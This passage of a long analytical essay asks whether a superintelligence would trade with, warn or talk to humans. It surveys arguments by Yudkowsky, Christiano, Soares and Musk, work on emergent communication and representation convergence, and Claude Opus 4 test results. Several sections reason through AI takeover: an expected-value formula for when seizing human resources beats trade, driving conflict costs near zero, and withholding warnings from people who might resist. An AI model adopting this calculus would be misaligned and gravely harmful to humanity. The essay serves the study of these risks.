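In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to the whole planet. He is answering the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output if it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay.

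People might hope to buy the sunlight instead, which Yudkowsky compares to planning to get the $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo cookie. Even if the cookie is worth more than $77 to Arnault, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. To trade for the light, humanity would have to use it to produce more of what the superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if we could.

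He adds that comparative advantage didn't keep horses out of the glue factory once cars arrived. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work might be worth less than its hay. The usual calculation assumes that both workers will go on existing whatever happens, so it leaves out whether the weaker one's work is worth its upkeep. Yudkowsky makes a related point about the European colonisation of the Americas. Settlers could gain by trading with Native Americans, but the land might be worth more to them than the trade. In practice, settlers bought furs and deerskins for generations while also taking land.

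Horses never agreed to trade with anyone and owned nothing, and these differences from people could matter. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AIs are not perfect substitutes for humans. It also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive, and can own AIs and spend the profits on services that other people provide. A commenter objects that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that it will pay enough.

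Ownership is a better answer to that objection than skill. A person who owns part of an AI company, or the land under a solar farm, can have an income even if her own work is worth nothing. But this works only if she can keep what she owns, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens if a superintelligence can take it.

### What it would cost to take everything

Yudkowsky's critics reply that a fight usually leaves both sides worse off than a compromise would. Workers routinely get more than $77 out of billionaires, and some countries have almost no army but their stronger neighbours don't invade them. The critics say generosity has little to do with either. They also expect AIs to develop within an existing system of law and property. People, unlike horses, can make contracts with AIs, and an AI might get rich that way without overthrowing the system.

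Armstrong agrees that conquest is often a bad deal for nations, but he thinks their situation is different from a superintelligence's. Hardly any nation is better than another at everything, let alone by the margins in his example. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. Governments also dislike risk and have to persuade their own citizens. A superintelligence that wanted only our energy or land might face few of these obstacles.

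The disagreement is partly about quantities. Let T be what the AI gains from trade, R the value of what it could seize, p its chance of success, and C the cost of trying. If an attempt ends the trade whether it succeeds or not, the AI does better by trading when

T > pR − C.

In one version of Armstrong's example, the person can make 100 videos and the world lasts only a day. Trade saves the AI 10 joules per video, or 1,000 joules in total (T). The energy she would use is worth 1,000,000 joules (R). Armstrong says the AI would try to take that energy even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. At those odds the attempt yields 20 joules on average, enough for a single video, so his figure holds only if the AI would lose almost nothing by failing.

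If a failed attempt also ends the trade, the AI needs better odds than one in a thousand. If the attempt uses up 500,000 joules, the AI needs slightly better than even odds. So the critics are right that losses from conflict can make trade the better choice, even when the AI gains very little from trading.

Seizing the energy becomes more worthwhile the longer the AI can keep it. If the same arrangement lasted 1,000 days, a successful AI would fight only once and keep the energy every day afterwards. An attempt that used 500,000 joules would then be worthwhile with about a one in 670 chance of success. The AI might still hold back if failing would also mean losing most of what it already had.

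People who side with Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to bring C close to zero, for example by using weapons too small to notice until it was too late. They also doubt that property rights would protect us for long. If a group of superintelligences did all the work and humans only collected the income, the superintelligences would share an interest in ending the arrangement.

The critics consider a near-zero cost speculative. AIs that relied on property rights when dealing with each other would also have some reason not to weaken those rights. Nobody has measured C or p for a superintelligence, and the theory of comparative advantage can't be used to estimate them, because it assumes that neither side will rob the other.

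### Paying people to stay out of the way

People with no useful skills can still move aside, not interfere, or keep to an agreement. In one of Grace's best examples, we would like ants to clean our pipes, but many of us would be happy if they just left the kitchen.

Others who defend the possibility of trade make the same point about mosquitoes. We could give them stored animal blood if they agreed never to bite anyone again, and both sides would be better off. We can't make this offer because a mosquito can't understand it or commit to anything. But even if mosquitoes could negotiate, people might prefer to eradicate them, especially if eradication became cheap.

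A machine may have reason to talk to someone who could otherwise damage its equipment. Suppose Marta can jam the gate of the river machine's dam, and will do so if the machine floods her field without warning. Repairs would cost the machine 50. It could prevent the damage by posting a guard, which costs 8, or by telling her about the flood and giving her hay worth 3 if she agrees to leave the gate alone. If it expects her to keep her word, the agreement saves it 5 compared with the guard.

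The machine wouldn't need her agreement if she couldn't damage the gate, or if it could post a guard for only 1. Her restraint is therefore worth no more to the machine than the harm she could do or the cost of the cheapest other way to prevent it, whichever is less. The machine gains from a deal only if her restraint is worth more than it spends on sending the message and paying her.

Marta's reliability also matters. If there is a one in ten chance that she takes the hay and jams the gate anyway, the agreement costs the machine 3 plus an average of 5 in repairs, which is as much as the guard costs. The machine would prefer to negotiate only if it thought she was more reliable than that, and she would need some reason to believe that the hay was coming.

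Human restraint can still be valuable to a superintelligence that has no use for human work. A machine that runs every factory better than people could may still depend on power lines that cross their farms, and so need them not to damage the lines. Or a well-guarded machine might be in no danger from people but still want something they make.

The balance of power affects both whether the machine sends a message and what it offers. A machine that relies on people for electricity, chips and repairs has a strong reason to negotiate, and they can ask for a lot in return. As it learns to supply and defend itself, they can ask for less. It could still have a good reason to talk, but "Go over there and we won't kill you," which is a threat as well as an offer, might be the best offer available to people whose only alternative is to fight and lose.

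If people become weak enough, even that message may not be worth sending. Builders pouring concrete don't warn the ants underneath, but they have no way to, whereas a machine that already speaks our languages can warn us with almost no effort. It might therefore keep telling us to move long after it stopped needing our work, as long as moving us by force was more trouble than writing a sentence.

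But if Marta learns on Tuesday that the flood is coming on Thursday, she has two days to jam the gate. A machine that expects her to resist may therefore prefer not to warn her.

Being dangerous doesn't always improve someone's bargaining position either. If Marta could destroy the whole dam, the machine would gain more from an agreement with her, but also more from getting rid of her. It has a reason to keep negotiating if it would lose a lot by attacking her or if the attack might fail. If it could remove the danger for good with little loss, her power to do harm would be a reason to attack.

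Dealing with humanity is harder than dealing with Marta, because nobody can promise restraint on behalf of eight billion people. A government could agree to leave the dam alone, but its promise would be worth little to the machine unless the government could stop its citizens from sabotaging the gate. If a single saboteur could do serious damage, the machine might need a guard anyway, and an agreement would then help only if it allowed for a smaller guard.

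## Whether it might talk without needing anything

People often talk to others without needing information or goods from them. A superintelligence might do the same because it found people interesting, cared what happened to them, or had acquired the habit in training.

### Curiosity

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the language model Grok, has argued for years that a curious machine would want humans around. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting than people.

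Musk gave a longer version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that a mind with this aim must be curious and would want to see where humanity goes. He said that eliminating people would free material for only slightly more robots, and the machine would lose what it could have learned by watching people develop. He called this a matter of probability and acknowledged that Grok might not keep to its mission.

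Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, and we aren't spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that we have at least given chimpanzees protected zones. He had more trouble with Patel's other objection, that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the machine could turn them into. Musk assumed in his reply that the replacements would be identical robots. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why a machine that wanted variety wouldn't make the robots different from each other. He also points out that, for a machine trying to understand things, humanity's future would be easiest to predict if no humans were left.

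Even if Musk is right, his argument only gives a superintelligence a reason to watch us, which it could do without talking to us. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2024) takes his comparison of people to trees to mean that AI may find us boring. But even a botanist, who finds trees interesting, can study them without talking to them. Universe Today reports that Steven Dick, who writes about the search for alien intelligence, similarly thinks machine civilisations might be more interested in receiving our messages than in talking to us.

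Curiosity can even be a reason to stay silent. If the river machine wanted to know how farmers behave in a flood they didn't expect, warning Marta would change the behavior it wanted to observe. But to learn what she would most hate to lose, it would probably do better to ask her.

Susan Schneider's gut feeling was that superintelligent aliens wouldn't want to contact us, and her essay for Nautilus suggests a possible reason. The essay is mainly about consciousness, which in humans goes with learning new things, and she asks what could be new to a mind with expert knowledge of every field. But a mind could know all of biology and economics without knowing what a particular person will say tomorrow, so it would still have things to learn from us, though it might not care to learn them. Schneider told Motherboard that if superintelligent aliens "were interested in us, we probably wouldn't be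 here," so she doesn't think we should hope for their interest.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the website for their book, argues that a machine could do the useful work of curiosity without the feeling. A person who hears a strange squawk in the bathroom feels an urge to look, but a machine could investigate odd noises as a policy because doing so has often been worthwhile. It would estimate the value of information, and would study people only while it expected the results to help with something else.

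A search for the best option can end in repetition. For example, a machine that wants to eat tasty cheesecake might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, then make the best one for the rest of time. A superintelligence's conversations with humans could end the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a machine that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with this more efficient calculation. That is hard to reconcile with another of their arguments. They say a machine that wanted to fill the universe with titanium cubes would refuse to be changed into one that wanted happiness, because the result would be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a machine that valued discovery for its own sake should refuse to become one that investigated only what was useful. The replacement is plausible if curiosity was only a means to some other goal, but they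 concede that language models might come to value some useful strategies as ends in themselves, as humans did.

*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that even if a superintelligence were curious, it could use our matter and energy to build minds more fascinating than ours. If it valued us as history, it might keep preserved brains, or a file recording how our atoms were arranged. It could study such an archive indefinitely without talking to anyone.

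### Slight concern

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that a machine might care about humans a tiny amount, meaning it would spend a small share of its resources helping existing weak agents get what they want. He argues that humans spend well over a millionth of their resources doing this for other animals. Since humans are the only example we have of intelligent minds, he finds it odd to be confident that machines would care a million times less. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

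One might object that humans also like art, which is no reason to think machines will. Christiano thinks the cases differ, since we would pick art as an example only because we happen to like it, whereas any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind. This addresses one source of bias, but he is still reasoning from a single species, which evolved in small groups whose members depended on each other.

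Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their habit of using empathy to predict each other. He concludes that a machine is very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano argues from the same list that if many separate accidents can each produce some kindness, other minds will probably have had a few of their own. Language models, for instance, learn to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for treating people well.

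A small share of a superintelligence's resources could be a great deal or far too little, depending on what it is needed for. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If a machine set aside a billionth of that output for us, that would be about twice what it needed to leave Earth its sunlight, while a trillionth would be only about 1/450 of what was needed.

Talking to us would take far less energy than leaving us the sunlight. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times as much power as humanity now uses. That is more than 45 kilowatts for each of eight billion people, which should be plenty for a conversation. A machine could therefore care enough to talk to us but still take the sunlight.

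Critics of Christiano's view argue that other goals could easily outweigh a machine's slight care for humans. Suppose a machine would give up a small amount of resources to keep a person alive. While Earth is intact, breathable air is already there, and that amount might be enough. Once the machine has taken the planet apart for materials, it would have to supply a breathable atmosphere, which would take more resources than it is willing to give up. The machine might also prefer a world with one more happy human only if everything else were equal, and because that is never the case, the preference would not affect what it does.

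Soares mainly objects that there are many ways to care about what weak agents want, and most would go badly for us. A machine might grant people's wishes literally, harming all but the most careful wishers. It might serve a baby's present wishes and never let the baby grow up. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship, whether or not it wanted to learn. Others imagine a machine that values one process in the human brain and fills the world with chips that run only that process.

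Christiano replies that when people try to help someone and find that he hates the help, they normally ask him what he wants and try something else. They don't need a perfect theory of his wishes to learn that he would rather not be murdered. Soares says the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a machine might keep humans alive and warp them rather than kill them.

Whether a machine that cared about people would talk to them also depends on what it cared about. If it cared whether Marta got what she wanted, it would have a reason to ask her, unless it could predict her answer. It would also have a reason to warn her about the flood so that she could decide what to do. If it cared only that she was alive and calm, it might move her in her sleep.

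### What a superintelligence might value

Schneider suggests that whether an AI values us may depend on whether it is conscious. A conscious machine could use its own experience to recognise that we have experiences too, much as most people recoil from killing a chimpanzee but not from eating an apple. She fears that the most capable systems won't be conscious, because an expert mind could work more efficiently without consciousness, as a driver does on a familiar road. Christiano deliberately leaves sentience out of his argument, which is about care for anything that has preferences. A machine might recognise preferences without feeling anything itself.

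The philosopher Tim Mulgan asks whether a superintelligence would keep the care its designers built into it. In *What might superintelligences value?*, an article for Oxford University Press's blog, he contrasts two views of desire. The first, which he takes from David Hume, is that reason can't criticise our desires, so a superintelligence could know everything and still want only paperclips. The second, which he takes from Immanuel Kant, is that some things are worth wanting, and rational beings who learn more will end up wanting the same things.

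Mulgan thinks the second view is less reassuring than it sounds, because trying to make a machine friendly could leave us worse off than leaving it alone. To help us reliably, he argues, a machine must understand from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can thwart, so it must be a rational agent. If Kant is right, its values will then converge with those of other rational agents, but humans may not matter under those shared values. The machine might discover some cosmic purpose and reluctantly set us aside to pursue it.

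A commenter on the article objects to its account of both philosophers. Hume knew that facts can change desires. For example, a man who wants a glass of gin will stop wanting it when he learns that it contains petrol. Kant's moral law is a formal principle that doesn't direct anyone towards a particular goal. Kant also held that we must never treat rational beings merely as means. A machine that came to accept this would have a reason to explain itself to people even if it needed nothing from them, because deceiving or steering them would be a way of using them. Whether convergence favoured conversation or ended it would therefore depend on what minds converged on.

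### A habit left by training

Developers got language models to talk to people by adjusting their weights to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely, without having to persuade them that talking was worthwhile. A descendant of these models might keep talking to us because training had made talking part of how it acts, just as a person raised to greet the neighbours may do so all her life without working out what she gains by it.

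This is the best reason to expect that a superintelligence built from language models would talk, at least at first, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what all minds want. The reason doesn't apply to the aliens in Schneider's essay. But a tendency to reply is weaker than a wish to talk. An ordinary chatbot produces text only when somebody sends it a message, and someone who sees only its replies can't tell whether it would ever start a conversation.

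The machine might also drop the habit if its options changed. Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat because that taste led them to nourishing food. Once people could make ice cream, they satisfied the taste in a way that had little to do with nourishment. A machine whose training left it with a taste for conversation might build partners who were quicker than we are and always asked the kind of question it liked.

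Christiano answers that humans stayed somewhat kind even though our circumstances changed enormously. He takes more seriously the fact that developers keep training a machine as it becomes more capable, whereas evolution had little time to act on humans after we became clever. This training would eventually remove kindness if it were a handicap, but he doubts that it would be one in most cases.

Whether training strengthens a system's habit of talking to people may depend on the work it is trained to do. Developers reward a chatbot for answering people well, so more training of that kind should strengthen the habit. But a system that works alone for days might score better if it stopped asking people questions. Patel told Musk that most of the computing power used in training now goes toward teaching models to solve problems.

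### What Claude models choose

Anthropic tested what its language model Claude Opus 4 does when given a choice, and published the results in May 2025 in the system card, a technical report released with the model. Researchers had the model choose between tasks, with the option of doing none. It preferred more than 90% of the tasks with positive or neutral effects to doing none, and it avoided harmful ones. The researchers also let it end conversations with simulated users, and it tended to do so when the user persisted with harmful requests.

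In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a similar ability to end conversations in its consumer chat app. It intended this as a last resort with persistently abusive or harmful users, and told the models not to use it when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others.

The choices look like a preference for helping people over doing nothing. But they closely match what Anthropic trains its models to do, so they are good evidence that the training worked, but not of what a model would want without it. The alternative to the task was also very limited. A person who would rather work than stare at a wall may still prefer a holiday, and a superintelligence would have many more things to do than the model had. Finally, a model's choices and statements may not accurately reflect its preferences.

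Anthropic also left pairs of Claude Opus 4 models to talk to each other, with open-ended prompts such as one telling them they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the models soon discussed consciousness or the nature of their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of a set of thirty-turn conversations, about 96 times on average. Towards the end, the models often thanked each other profusely and exchanged spiritual phrases, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic said it hadn't intentionally trained them to do this. In other tests, where researchers gave the models particular tasks or roles, about 13% of the conversations developed the same pattern within fifty turns.

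These two models talked at length although neither needed anything from the other. This supports the idea that training can leave a model disposed to converse whether or not conversation is useful to it. But the disposition worked just as well with no human in the conversation.

The subject they settled on may be weak evidence of what either model would seek out. Each reply becomes part of what the other model reads next, so a slight tendency toward one theme can grow. If every turn made a theme 10% more prominent, it would be about 17 times as prominent after thirty turns. A person who kept changing the subject would interrupt that growth.

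## Whether different minds would share concepts

The two Claude models understood each other easily because they were copies of one network that had learned from human writing. A superintelligence might have much less in common with the people it wanted to talk to. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Minsky (1985) expected that we could converse even with aliens because they would think in ways similar to ours, though he admitted that his arguments for this were very weak.

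### Why minds might find the same ideas

Minsky argues that because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, any intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and must remember the procedures that helped it reach its goals. He calls this principle "economics".

A mind needs objects because whole scenes almost never repeat. Suppose Marta's field has 50 features, each present or absent, such as a wet patch by the gate or a cow under the tree. They can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so a mind that took in each scene as an indivisible whole would never see the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. A mind that groups some of the features into a cow can use what it learned about cows yesterday, even though the light and the grass have changed. More memory wouldn't help, since 300 features have more combinations than the observable universe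 has atoms.

Thinking about causes helps the mind predict what its actions will do, and thinking about goals lets it break a hard problem into easier ones. He thinks human grammar reflects this way of thinking, with nouns for objects and verbs for changes. English speakers even supply an actor where there is none, such as the "it" in "it will start to rain".

This argument shows that a limited mind has to group things, but not that two minds would choose the same groups. Where Marta sees a cow and a puddle, the river machine might treat the cow's weight and the wet ground under it as one object, because together they affect how fast the bank erodes.

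His other principle, "sparseness", addresses this gap. It holds that some ideas have no close alternatives, because anything similar is either the same idea or vastly more complicated. Minds that try simple ideas first will therefore tend to find the same ones, even if they have nothing else in common.

### Counting machines

Minsky based the sparseness principle partly on an experiment with Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols according to a finite set of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the possible machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky expected machines that count slightly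 differently to appear only much later in the list, with far more complicated rules.

He also argued that nobody can change arithmetic just a little. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we have corrected all the other sums, we have the same arithmetic with different names for the numbers.

We could instead make two numbers equal, such as 139 and 145. Then 6 has to equal zero, and 4 + 5 = 3. This kind of arithmetic is useful for some things, such as telling time on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. But it wouldn't work for a farmer counting her herd, because she couldn't tell twelve cows from none.

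His explanation is that a few short rules generate all of arithmetic, and that there aren't many short sets of rules. A small change in the results therefore can't usually come from a small change in the rules.

The survey is good evidence that counting is easy to find, but it covered only one kind of machine. Which ideas are simple depends partly on the basic steps a mind can take, so a mind with different steps might try ideas in a different order. Counting is also a very small part of what people talk about, and Minsky only suspected that objects, causes and goals are equally hard to alter. He thought the ideas needed for commerce might also be simple enough to share, which would support Grace's view that trade needs few concepts. But he warned that introspection is a poor guide to simplicity. For example, standing on two feet feels easy to us, but some aliens might find it astonishing.

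Minsky limited his conclusion to aliens that are willing to cooperate and whose concerns haven't moved too far beyond ours. His arguments may apply only to minds that still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He thought communication with a mind that had evolved beyond that stage might be impossible, except perhaps about how it keeps account of space and time. A superintelligence could be such a mind, but it would still have to manage limited energy and materials.

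### A language built on arithmetic

If both sides know arithmetic, a sender could use it to teach the receiver a language. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed such a language, called Lincos, which teaches by example. A sender might transmit five pulses, a new signal and two pulses, then four pulses, the same signal and one pulse, and so on until the receiver realises that the signal means "is greater than". More examples introduce equality, addition and symbols that stand for any number. Lincos then covers time, followed by conversations in which imaginary speakers set each other sums and judge the answers, so that the receiver can learn words for asking, answering, good and bad. Freudenthal also made miniature models for discussing social and administrative matters, and Minsky's intuition was that sparseness would support even these.

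The later lessons depend on more than arithmetic, because a receiver that had never asked anyone a question might see the conversations as lists of sums with unexplained signals between them.

### Different lives, different meanings

Sceptics argue that people work out what a signal means by guessing what the sender is trying to do, and that they do this by assuming the sender has perceptions and aims much like their own. If Marta's neighbour points at a black cloud and starts to run, she understands him because she also expects hail and wants to avoid it.

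On this view, a creature develops concepts to carry out the task that its body, senses, surroundings and drives, such as hunger and pain, together set for it. Two creatures can communicate only if they have had similar experiences and those experiences matter to them in similar ways. Otherwise, a signal that means something to one might mean something else, or nothing, to the other. People might not even notice a signal about something that has never mattered to a human.

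In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) recall two older versions of this idea. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, so that a tick's world is made up of differences in heat and a bat's of echoes. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein said that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk.

Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, make a related criticism of computer simulations of language, most of which treat meaning as a match between signals and things. But when a builder calls out for a stone of a certain shape, he wants his assistant to pass it to him, and the call has worked if the assistant does.

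Honeyguides are a problem for the strong form of this view. A bird and a hunter have very different bodies, and to cooperate they need to care about the same nest, but they can have different reasons.

A superintelligence also might not need to imagine itself in our place to understand us. A doctor who has never smoked can learn how cigarette cravings work and what smokers mean when they describe them. Likewise, a machine with enough data about people could learn what hunger makes them say and do without ever being hungry. People would find it much harder to understand a drive that only the machine had, because they couldn't compare it with anything of their own and might have little data about it.

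Even the sceptics accept that a machine that lived among people and had a humanlike body, senses and drives might develop concepts close enough to ours for communication.

### Signals that look like noise

The sceptics' other argument is about compression, which means rewriting a message in a shorter form from which the receiver can recover the original. Suppose the river machine records the state of its gate every hour for a day, using A for open and B for shut:

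AAAAAAAABBBBBBBBBBBBAAAA

It can shorten the same record to 8A12B4A and send 7 characters instead of 24. The receiver needs a decoder, which here is the rule that each number is the count of the letter after it.

A better decoder allows an even shorter message. If the gate always follows one of four daily schedules and both sides have a list of them, two binary digits are enough for a day and 730 for a year. If the machine picks each day's schedule at random, someone without the list couldn't tell those 730 digits from a record of coin tosses.

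Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that reproduces a message its Kolmogorov complexity. Like random noise, that program contains no pattern that anyone could use to shorten it further. If an advanced civilisation compressed its radio messages this far to save energy, we might mistake them for static.

The sceptics extend the argument from signals to thoughts. Generalising well is closely related to compression, because both depend on finding a short rule that covers many cases. A superintelligence would be extremely good at finding such rules, so its reasons might look as meaningless to us as the 730 digits.

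As an argument about signals, this doesn't apply to a machine that wants people to understand it, because it could send the long version. The sceptics accept this, and say that the more intelligent side has to express itself in terms the other can follow. A sender also has a reason not to compress everything. If interference changes one of the 730 digits, the receiver will read a different but valid schedule and won't notice the mistake. Some repetition guards against this and also gives a stranger a pattern to look for. Compression would therefore make it hard to overhear machines talking to each other, but it needn't stop them from talking to us.

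The argument about thoughts is stronger, but a short rule isn't necessarily hard to understand. Anyone who knows the code can read 8A12B4A more easily than the 24 letters, and Newton's short laws make the planets' movements easier to understand than a table of their positions would. The stranger can't read the 730 digits because she lacks the list, not because the message is short.

Compression might help minds share concepts, because capable minds that all look for the shortest rules may often find the same ones, as the sparseness principle predicts. But the shortest rule for a complicated subject can still be very long. Even when compressed, the best rule for predicting landslides from ten thousand readings might be far too long for Marta or her hydrologist to hold in mind.

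### Codes that machines invent

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, studied the codes that neural networks develop to communicate with each other. A "speaker" network received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a string of symbols to a "listener" network, which had to identify the input. The symbols had no preset meanings. Like words in a human language, some inputs appeared much more often than others. The most common appeared 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousandth as often.

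Human languages tend to give common words short forms. The networks did the opposite and gave the most common inputs the longest messages, up to the limit of 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, an efficient code would have needed at most three symbols per message, including the one that marks the end.

The networks had used long messages because these are easier for a listener to tell apart and took the speaker no extra effort. When Chaabouni and colleagues penalised long messages, the networks began to use shorter ones for common inputs. People also prefer longer messages in experiments where length takes no extra effort. This suggests that whether agents compress their messages depends on the pressure to be brief, and not simply on whether they are machines.

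But a wasteful code can still be hard to understand. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a game in which one network sees two photographs, perhaps of a dog and a car, and sends a symbol to help another network pick the right one. The networks learned to do this well. When other researchers tested a trained pair on images of random noise, the networks did nearly as well as they had with photographs, so their symbols probably compared superficial features of the two images, such as brightness. Someone who had seen the code used only with photographs might have wrongly concluded that the symbols meant "dog" and "car".

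Some of the codes that Lazaridou and Baroni describe are easier to relate to human language. In one, the message for a pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where the first number meant food, the second baked food and the third pizza. In another experiment, the invented codes tended to divide up their subject matter in simple ways, as human languages do. Two networks sometimes develop different codes for the same things, but adding a third can be enough to make all three settle on a shared code.

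These were small networks that played simple games, so their codes are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would invent. But they show that two systems can succeed at a shared task without sharing concepts, because the networks in the photograph game needed only a shared signal that was good enough to win.

### Whether neural networks converge

Researchers have also tested for shared concepts by comparing the internal states of separately trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a common statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In their analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and networks that learn from either should end up with similar representations of the world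 behind both.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared networks by checking which things each one treats as similar. It used about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, a vision network picked out the ten other pictures it represented most similarly, and a language network did the same with the captions. The picture's score was the fraction of the ten that matched, so three matches gave a score of 0.3.

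More capable language networks agreed more with vision networks, but the highest average score was only about 0.16. That is 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 matches expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected large differences or strong agreement obscured by noise. They also compared 78 vision networks with each other and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations.

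"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks may come to represent the world in similar ways. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. The last reason is close to Minsky's sparseness principle.

Huh and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified world. Certain networks learn to represent two observations, a and b, as similar to the degree that

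K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

is large, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. For example, if rain and floods each appear in 10% of observations, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, the ratio is 4.

A network trained on photographs and another trained on text would learn the same value for this ratio if every event produced exactly one distinct picture and one distinct description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the real world doesn't meet this condition. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and no picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof therefore guarantees nothing about a mind whose senses pick up different things from ours.

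### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks organise the same subject in the same way, we should be able to translate between them without being told which of their internal states match. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this for text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

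The researchers trained a translator network on a million embeddings from each of two other networks, with no texts in common between the two sets. They trained it to produce embeddings that resembled the target network's, to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other network's form and back, and to preserve how similar the texts were to each other.

They then gave it new texts and checked whether each translated embedding was closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates. It was right 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Some pairs were easy because both networks came from the same earlier model, so their embeddings nearly always matched without translation. But the translator was also this accurate with unrelated pairs, whose untranslated embeddings hardly ever matched.

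The translator had learned from people's questions and Wikipedia answers to them. When Jha and colleagues tried it on medical records, it was right between 1% and 60% of the time for networks from different families. With a network that had also learned from images, the results ranged from 0% to 72%. The translator also needed a lot of data, as one version was right about 1% of the time with 10,000 embeddings from one of the networks and 81% of the time with 50,000.

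This is the most impressive evidence of convergence, because the translator found the matches from structure alone. Jha and colleagues claim only that the translator works for networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective, and all of their networks had learned from human text.

### How much of the agreement is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of a network can inflate similarity scores. Wider networks use longer lists of numbers, and with a limited number of examples, two long lists can look related by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, while two with 48 have 2,304, so the best match is more likely to be due to chance.

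To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured the scores again. They set a threshold that nearly all the shuffled scores fell below, counted only the part of the real score above it, and rescaled that part so that a perfect score would still be 1. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

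They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities. The correction reduced its correlation with the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So more capable networks agree more about which things are close to each other. But they don't agree about how far apart those neighbours are, and there is much less evidence that they agree about the overall arrangement.

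Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that it can remove the trend in CKA because of how it handles the best match over all layers, and they conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement is still an open question.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the agreement about neighbours is very detailed. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the average score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two networks might now choose different but sensible matches, with the vision network picking a car photographed from the same angle and the language network picking a caption about the same model of car.

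Two vision networks, or two language networks, still agreed with each other in the larger collections. Vision and language networks also still agreed when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The two kinds of network seem to share broad categories such as cars, but not the finer distinctions within them. Their agreement had increased as language networks became more capable, but the increase levelled off in recent models, so it is risky to assume that a superintelligence would agree with us more than present systems agree with each other.

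Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models that represent a problem the same way also reason about it the same way. They gave 16 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the models' internal states using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.875 in the layers before a model's internal state showed whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers.

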